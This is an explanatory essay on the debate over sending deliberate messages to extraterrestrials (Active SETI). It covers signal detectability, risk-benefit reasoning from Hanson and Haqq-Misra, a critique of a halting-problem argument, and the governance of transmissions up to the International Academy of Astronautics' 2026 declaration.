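A transmission's long range does little to help a listener outside its beam. Fan and colleagues analysed 20 years of the network's schedules and found that its transmissions covered about 15 percent of the sky, mostly near the plane of the planets' orbits. During those years, an observer who listened while seeing Earth and Mars line up would have had a 77 percent chance of catching a transmission. For a random observer at a random time, the chance was about 400,000 times smaller, or roughly 1 in 500,000.

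Billingham and Benford reach a similar figure for the Arecibo radar, which operated until shortly before the telescope collapsed in 2020. Its beam covered about 1/100,000 of the sky, so there was a 2 percent chance that it contained one of the 2,000 or so suitable stars within 100 light years. They multiply this by the fraction of the year that the radar spent in its most detectable mode, which was one hour, and get 1 in 500,000. But that is the chance at a single random moment. Over decades the radar pointed in many directions, and on average one in 50 of those would have included a suitable star. Detection is unlikely because somebody there would have to be listening during the few minutes when the beam pointed at them.

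Past messages were harder to detect than the strongest radar. Lone Signal, a messaging project that paid for the study by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, sent a signal that even the one-square-kilometre receiver could not detect beyond 1.5 light years. The researchers conclude that messages like this add no significant risk. A continuous narrowband transmission from Evpatoria would be different because listeners in its path could detect it far beyond the range of our television signals. This is a problem for Vakoch because the barn door argument works best for weak, brief messages that hardly anyone will notice, but he needs long, powerful ones to have much hope of a reply.

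A message can also be detectable without being readable. Billingham and Benford calculated that a telescope like Evpatoria's could read the slow version of Cosmic Call 1 from only 3 light years away, but could detect it from 108 light years away by adding up the signal's energy over four hours. The target stars were between 32 and 70 light years away. Recipients there with equipment like ours could have detected the transmission but not read it, so they would have missed the benefit Vakoch hopes for, which is learning how we see the world.

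### If they already know, what would a message change?

Brin's sharpest objection is to the argument's logic. He asks why advocates of Active SETI try so hard to attract extraterrestrials' attention if they already know about us. He quotes the former diplomat Michael Michaud, who observed that these advocates "want their efforts to have consequences".

Vakoch returns to his point that only a deliberate signal shows we want contact. He links it to the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. On this view, extraterrestrials know about us but stay silent to avoid interfering with our development. Vakoch grants that some versions leave little hope of a reply. Extraterrestrials who wanted to keep Earth as an undisturbed laboratory, for example, would ruin their experiment by answering. But others might be free to reply once we asked.

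Brin answers that people have already asked any aliens watching us to respond. In 1996 the anthropologist Allen Tough set up a website, Invitation to ETI, for any alien probe that might be monitoring our computer networks. Brin contributed thirteen messages, each for watchers with a different reason for staying silent, and he has repeated the request many times on the radio. Tough never received a reply that he could verify.

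This is good evidence against watchers who are close enough to read the internet and willing to respond to a polite request. *The Search for Technosignatures* presents Vakoch's 2011 argument mainly as a way to prompt a response from such watchers in our own solar system, and a radio beam to the stars seems unnecessary for reaching them. But a civilization 50 light years away might know us only from television and radar. It couldn't have read Tough's website, so it hasn't refused to reply.

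A request for contact could also have effects that Vakoch does not want. Hanson points out that we can just as easily imagine aliens who reward newcomers for staying quiet, or who destroy them for speaking above their status. If a message can change how a friendly civilization behaves, Vakoch needs some reason to think it would not also change how a hostile one behaves. He could say that a hostile civilization that already knew about us would not need a message to prompt an attack. That is plausible if it had already decided to attack, but less so if it was undecided or had dismissed us as harmless.

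Shostak has pointed to our leakage, suggesting that people who fear messages might begin by shutting down the radar at the local airport. Airport radar is a poor example, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues considered it too weak to include in their comparison. Hanson accepts the point about powerful radar but draws the opposite conclusion, that if accidental signals carry the same risk, we should ask whether they are worth that risk too.

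### Listeners whom only a message would reach

Hanson replies to the barn door argument by imagining extraterrestrials who differ in how far away they are, how hard they listen and how lucky they are. Nearby civilizations that listen hard and get lucky already know about us, while distant ones that listen little and are unlucky do not. Some civilizations between these extremes would learn of us only if we transmitted on purpose.

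One example is a civilization 200 light years away with a one-square-kilometre receiver. By the figures above, our television would be too faint for it to detect, and it might never look toward Earth during the brief moment when a radar beam swept past. A strong narrowband message, repeated for years, would give it many chances to detect us. A civilization 40 light years away with the same receiver could detect our television without such a message, provided it looked.

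Vakoch accepted part of this when Mounk asked about a civilization 1,000 light years away. He said a powerful message could reveal us to it for the first time, but that such stars are not interesting targets because we would wait 2,000 years for a reply.

A beam continues past its target and can reach other stars. At the density of stars near the Sun, the narrow Evpatoria beam would cross on average only about 0.4 stars within 1,000 light years, besides its target. If it ran along the plane of the galaxy and the density stayed the same, it would cross some 3,000 stars within 20,000 light years, the distance at which a one-square-kilometre receiver could still detect a narrowband signal. A programme with 1,000 targets could therefore reach up to three million other stars.

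Distance would at least delay an attack. Our signal would take 1,000 years to reach a target 1,000 light years away, and a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then take 10,000 years to reach Earth. The delay would be much shorter for the nearest targets. If somebody at Luyten's Star received the 2017 message and launched such a craft at once, it would arrive in the 2150s.

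## How should the choice be made under such uncertainty, and by whom?

Nobody knows how likely a powerful message is to bring help or an attack. In Cato Unbound's *Pascal's Alien Wager*, Hanson argues that we can still compare the two outcomes by estimating two ratios. The value ratio is the loss we would suffer if extraterrestrials destroyed us, divided by the gain if they sent us useful information. The chance ratio is the chance that transmitting leads somebody to help us, divided by the chance that it leads somebody to destroy us. If the transmission itself costs little, it is worthwhile when the chance ratio is larger than the value ratio:

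p(help) / p(destruction) > loss / gain.

Hanson guesses that the chance ratio is less than 100 and the value ratio is at least 1,000. Even at 100 and 1,000, the expected loss is ten times the expected gain. If contact of any kind were a thousand times less likely than we thought, the expected loss and gain would both be smaller, but their ratio would be the same.

Other guesses reverse the result. In de Vladar's example, the damage was only five times the reward, so a chance ratio of 100 would make the expected gain 20 times the expected loss. If the lessons in stability that Vakoch hopes for lowered our risk of extinction by five percentage points, the gain would be about a twentieth of the loss, and at the same chance ratio the expected gain would again exceed the expected loss.

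Hanson doubts that we would gain so much. He reasons that if a civilization is close enough to answer within centuries, there must be at least thousands in the galaxy, and it worries him that they all seem to keep quiet. If the nearest is much farther away, we will have died out or learned most of what it could teach us before its reply arrives. But if we have died out by then, an attack would also come too late to harm us.

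The chance ratio also depends on how many civilizations receive the message. If one civilization in 100 is hostile and the rest would help us, the ratio is 99 for a message that reaches one civilization but about 1.6 for a message that reaches 100. It falls because one friend is enough to provide the information, while each extra recipient adds to the danger. This favours a few carefully chosen targets over a large programme, unless friendly civilizations would also protect us.

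Hanson's title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes it wise to believe, because the reward would be great. The usual reply is that different gods might reward different behaviour. Hanson thinks Vakoch makes the same mistake as Pascal by considering only civilizations that help those who write first. If civilizations that reward silence are equally likely and equally generous, the two kinds cancel out, and only hostile civilizations still affect the decision.

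They need not be equally likely, however. Leaving newcomers alone until they ask for contact has an understandable purpose, and Brazil has a similar policy toward isolated peoples in the Amazon. A reward for silence is harder to explain. But for Vakoch's argument to hold under Hanson's value ratio, a message would have to be at least 1,000 times as likely to bring help as to bring destruction.

### How much risk is a radar worth?

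Hanson also tried to work out how much risk we should accept from accidental signals. In his first response to Brin, he used the planetary radar at Arecibo as an example. It cost about $10 million a year and spent about 2 percent of its time transmitting, so the transmissions cost roughly $200,000 a year. That was about two parts per billion of world income, which was about $85 trillion.

Hanson then assumed that spending more on the radar would bring little extra benefit, and that nobody had considered the danger from extraterrestrials when setting its budget. On these assumptions, the net benefit of transmitting should be roughly what we spend on it, or a few billionths of the value of the world's continued existence. He concluded that using the radar indefinitely would be a bad deal if it raised our chance of destruction by even one in a billion.

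The telescope has since collapsed, but the same reasoning applies to other transmitters. But it measures a radar's benefit by the money spent on it, so a more expensive radar would seem to justify a greater risk. If tracking asteroids with the radar reduced the chance of a catastrophic impact by more than it raised the chance of an attack, the radar made us safer, whatever it cost. As an easy precaution, Gertz suggests switching off the beam whenever an asteroid passes in front of a nearby star or the plane of the Milky Way.

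### Haqq-Misra's three policies

Haqq-Misra writes the value of transmitting as

U = p⟨M⟩ − C,

where p is the probability that extraterrestrials detect the message, ⟨M⟩ is the expected value of their response to us and C is the cost. If ⟨M⟩ is negative, transmitting is a mistake even if it is free. If ⟨M⟩ is positive, it still has to exceed C/p. For example, a message that costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of detection is worthwhile only if the expected response is worth more than $1 trillion.

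Hanson's two ratios determine the sign of ⟨M⟩, and his guesses make it negative. Haqq-Misra thinks we cannot know the sign before we detect somebody, so we have to choose an assumption. He describes three policies:

| Policy | Assumption | What we should do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | ⟨M⟩ is negative | Only listen, at least until we detect somebody |
| Assumed benevolence | ⟨M⟩ is positive | Listen, and transmit where the benefits justify the cost |
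| Preliminary neutrality | ⟨M⟩ is zero | Allow both until one succeeds, then stop transmitting for a global discussion |

He classes Vakoch's asymmetry argument as assuming benevolence but proposes preliminary neutrality. Under that policy there is no strong reason to spend public money on messages, but private sponsors may pay for their own.

Not knowing whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative is different from knowing that it is zero. It would be zero only if the possible benefits and harms cancelled exactly. Haqq-Misra also defends neutrality by arguing that contact is unlikely, but that is a reason to think p is small. A small p multiplied by the loss of humanity could still far exceed the cost of a transmitter. He also cites the lack of replies to the few messages that could have received one. But only one of the seven messages listed earlier, sent to Altair in 1983, had been out long enough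 for a reply when he wrote.

### Is the question undecidable?

Haqq-Misra offers a mathematical proof that nobody can determine the sign of ⟨M⟩ in advance. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

In his proof, Haqq-Misra first assumes that a machine could determine from all our evidence whether contact would be good or bad. He then constructs a second machine that halts only if the first reaches an answer. Whether the second machine halts is an instance of the halting problem, which is undecidable, so he concludes that the first machine cannot exist.

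Haqq-Misra's argument is backwards. To prove that a problem is undecidable, one has to show that a machine that solved it could also solve the halting problem. He shows only that his question can be written as a halting question, which is also true of very easy questions. For example, we could write a program that stops if 7 is odd and runs forever if 7 is even. Whether it stops is a halting question, but we know that it stops because 7 is odd.

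A second problem is that Turing's result concerns infinite collections of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in his sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" must be right, even if we can't tell which. Our difficulty with extraterrestrials is a lack of evidence, which the theory of computation does not address.

According to Haqq-Misra, the astronomer Alan Penny argued in 2012 that transmitting could be hugely beneficial or disastrous, and that we cannot tell which until we detect somebody. This simpler claim does not depend on the faulty proof. Haqq-Misra still held Penny's view in 2023, on The Planetary Society's podcast *Space Policy Edition*. He concludes that the need to learn more first cannot justify a moratorium, because only a detection would teach us what we need to know.

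Hanson disagrees, and says that because astronomy is advancing quickly, we should wait and learn more before transmitting. Better telescopes could show how common habitable planets are, and perhaps how often life arises. But if life turned out to be rare, help and harm would both become less likely, and the chance ratio might hardly change. To estimate that ratio, we need to know how civilizations behave. For example, it would be encouraging to see two of them living openly side by side, but that would already be a detection. So Penny is probably right about the sign of ⟨M⟩, though we can learn from astronomy how much is at stake, as Hanson argues.

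Even if Penny is right, a moratorium could make sense, though it would last until listening succeeded, which might be never. Gertz would accept a wait of decades or centuries. He noted in 2016 that Shostak, who favours transmitting, expected a detection within 20 years, and asked why Shostak could not wait at least that long. Gertz also rejects the argument that transmitting is acceptable because we have no evidence that it is dangerous. He writes that someone who knows nothing about mushrooms could use the same reasoning to justify eating any they found in the woods.

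### Who should decide?

Hanson worries that if each group decides for itself, the most optimistic group will transmit, whatever everyone else thinks. Suppose transmitting is a mistake, and 20 groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. Even if every group is careful and sincere, the chance that at least one transmits is 88 percent, and its signal cannot be recalled.

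Vakoch and Shostak proposed that the SETI Institute transmit to nearby stars, but its board rejected the plan. Gertz, who was on the board, writes that Vakoch then founded METI International to carry out such transmissions. METI International sent a message to Luyten's Star in 2017.

Gertz compares this with medicine, where researchers need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people. Astronomers have no such boards because they normally only observe, but he argues that sending a message is an experiment that could affect everyone. Billingham and Benford point to NASA's rules for bringing samples back from other worlds. NASA has these rules because nobody can say the biological risk is zero, and it quarantined the crew of Apollo 11. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) suggests extending the rules to interstellar messages.

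Billingham and Benford call for international symposia and a moratorium until there is a consensus. They argue that since nobody seems to object to consultation before replying to a signal, consultation must be even more important before we have detected one. This does not quite follow. After a detection, each transmission would matter more because we would know that somebody was there to receive it, though we would also know something about them.

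Shostak fears that consultation would lead to a permanent ban. He argues that if the worst outcome is extinction, no level of risk will be acceptable. Requiring unanimous consent would let the most pessimistic participants decide. Brin replies that geneticists paused some of their work to study its risks and then resumed it under agreed safety rules, a process associated with the Asilomar conferences of the 1970s. But geneticists could test their precautions in a laboratory. METI International (2017) scheduled a talk by Steven Dick, a former NASA chief historian, on whether a similar process was possible for messaging.

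Some philosophers and ethicists think this debate focuses too much on the size of the risk. *METI or REGRETTI* (2020) argues that the central question is whether the people exposed to the risk agree to it. Future generations would bear most of the consequences but cannot agree to them. In *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging*, DeMarines and Haramia (2020) therefore recommend a global, accountable body to set and enforce rules.

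Nobody knows what people alive today would choose. The SETI researcher Dan Werthimer said in 2017 that 98 percent of astronomers and SETI researchers considered messaging potentially dangerous. In *SETI vs METI Dispute*, Cowing (2017) asked for the poll behind that figure.

### Vakoch, Brin and the disputed votes

The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, an association of space experts, has come closest to deciding this question. Vakoch and Brin agree that the committee declined to call for international discussion before any transmission, but they disagree about how that happened.

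Vakoch writes that the proposal failed to win a majority of the 45-member committee in three votes. He suspects that some members found "international discussion" too vague and feared it meant approval by the United Nations, which would be unlikely to take up the subject before a detection. Others may have objected that people who were not planning transmissions were writing rules for those who were.

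Brin, who helped draft the clause, says it had majority support on SETI commissions and remained in the draft protocol for more than ten years. He claims that supporters of messaging then removed it at "rigged" meetings packed with their allies. He, Billingham and Michaud resigned from SETI committees in protest.

Both accounts could be true, since a clause can have a majority for years and then lose it. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, confirm that the committee prepared a draft on sending communications in 1995 and presented it to a United Nations committee in 2000. Nine critics of messaging, including Brin, later wrote in a statement published by Centauri Dreams as *METI* (2017) that the UN "noted the report and filed it". They blamed the failure of the second protocol on "a basic disagreement" and did not mention rigged meetings. This omission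 does not disprove Brin's charge of rigging, but the case for it rests on his own testimony.

Vakoch accepts that anyone who plans to transmit has an obligation to foster international discussion, even if no official body will host it. His examples are a SETI Institute workshop with speakers from six countries and a website, Earth Speaks, that collected proposed messages from more than 70. Both were about what to say, but the critics want a discussion of whether to transmit at all. The obligation also leaves the senders to judge when they have consulted enough.

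### The rules in 2026

The International Academy of Astronautics' current rules are in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), which replaced a 2010 version. Under these rules, researchers should take part in consultations through the United Nations and other representative bodies after a confirmed detection, and nobody should reply until the consultations have finished. A separate agreement is to set out the procedure.

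The 2010 version asked its signatories to obtain the "guidance and consent" of an international body before replying. The new version has no signatories and does not mention consent, but it tells researchers more plainly to wait. The wording was contentious. Garrett and colleagues report that the drafters tried a stricter version in 2024 and a milder one in August 2025. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. About that many received the August draft, and 30 of them responded to the main survey.

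None of this applies to Active SETI. According to a footnote, the academy's declaration does not address messages sent before a confirmed detection. Gertz wrote in 2016 that the original protocol explicitly forbade such messages, but the principle he quoted concerned only replies. *The Search for Technosignatures* confirms that no policy currently guides or limits messages sent before a detection. Even for replies, the declaration is a statement of good practice with no legal force.

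Vakoch doubts that anyone would obey the declaration's rule on replies. In an interview that Cowing quotes, he said that a detection would set off "a cacophony of responses from Earth", and that everyone who searches is therefore already endorsing transmissions. The declaration makes such responses more likely by asking discoverers to publish all their data, which would normally reveal where to aim. But expecting others to break a rule is different from endorsing what they do, and the prospect of uncontrolled replies is a reason to prepare better rules.

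Whether anyone could enforce a rule on transmitting depends on how powerful the signal is. Cortellesi, who favours messaging, thinks unauthorized transmissions are impossible to prevent and wants guidelines reasonable enough for senders to follow voluntarily. Hanson replies that far fewer people can send a powerful signal than can emit carbon dioxide, so transmissions should be easier to control than carbon emissions. Both have a point, since anyone can send a weak message that almost nobody could detect, but governments or research organizations run most of the few large radar dishes. Billingham and Benford estimate that a new beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. Regulators could therefore ignore weak messages and require approval for powerful ones.

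The philosopher Chelsea Haramia, who proposed the global body with DeMarines, has continued to work on what senders owe to everyone else. *The Search for Technosignatures* lists her book *Ethics and Extraterrestrial Communication: The Moral Responsibilities of Cosmic Messengers* for publication in 2026. According to the University of Bonn's *Dr. Chelsea Haramia Appointed Co-Director of the New Discovery and Futures Lab*, she also co-directs the SETI Institute's new Discovery and Futures Lab, which studies how societies might interpret and respond to the discovery of life beyond Earth.
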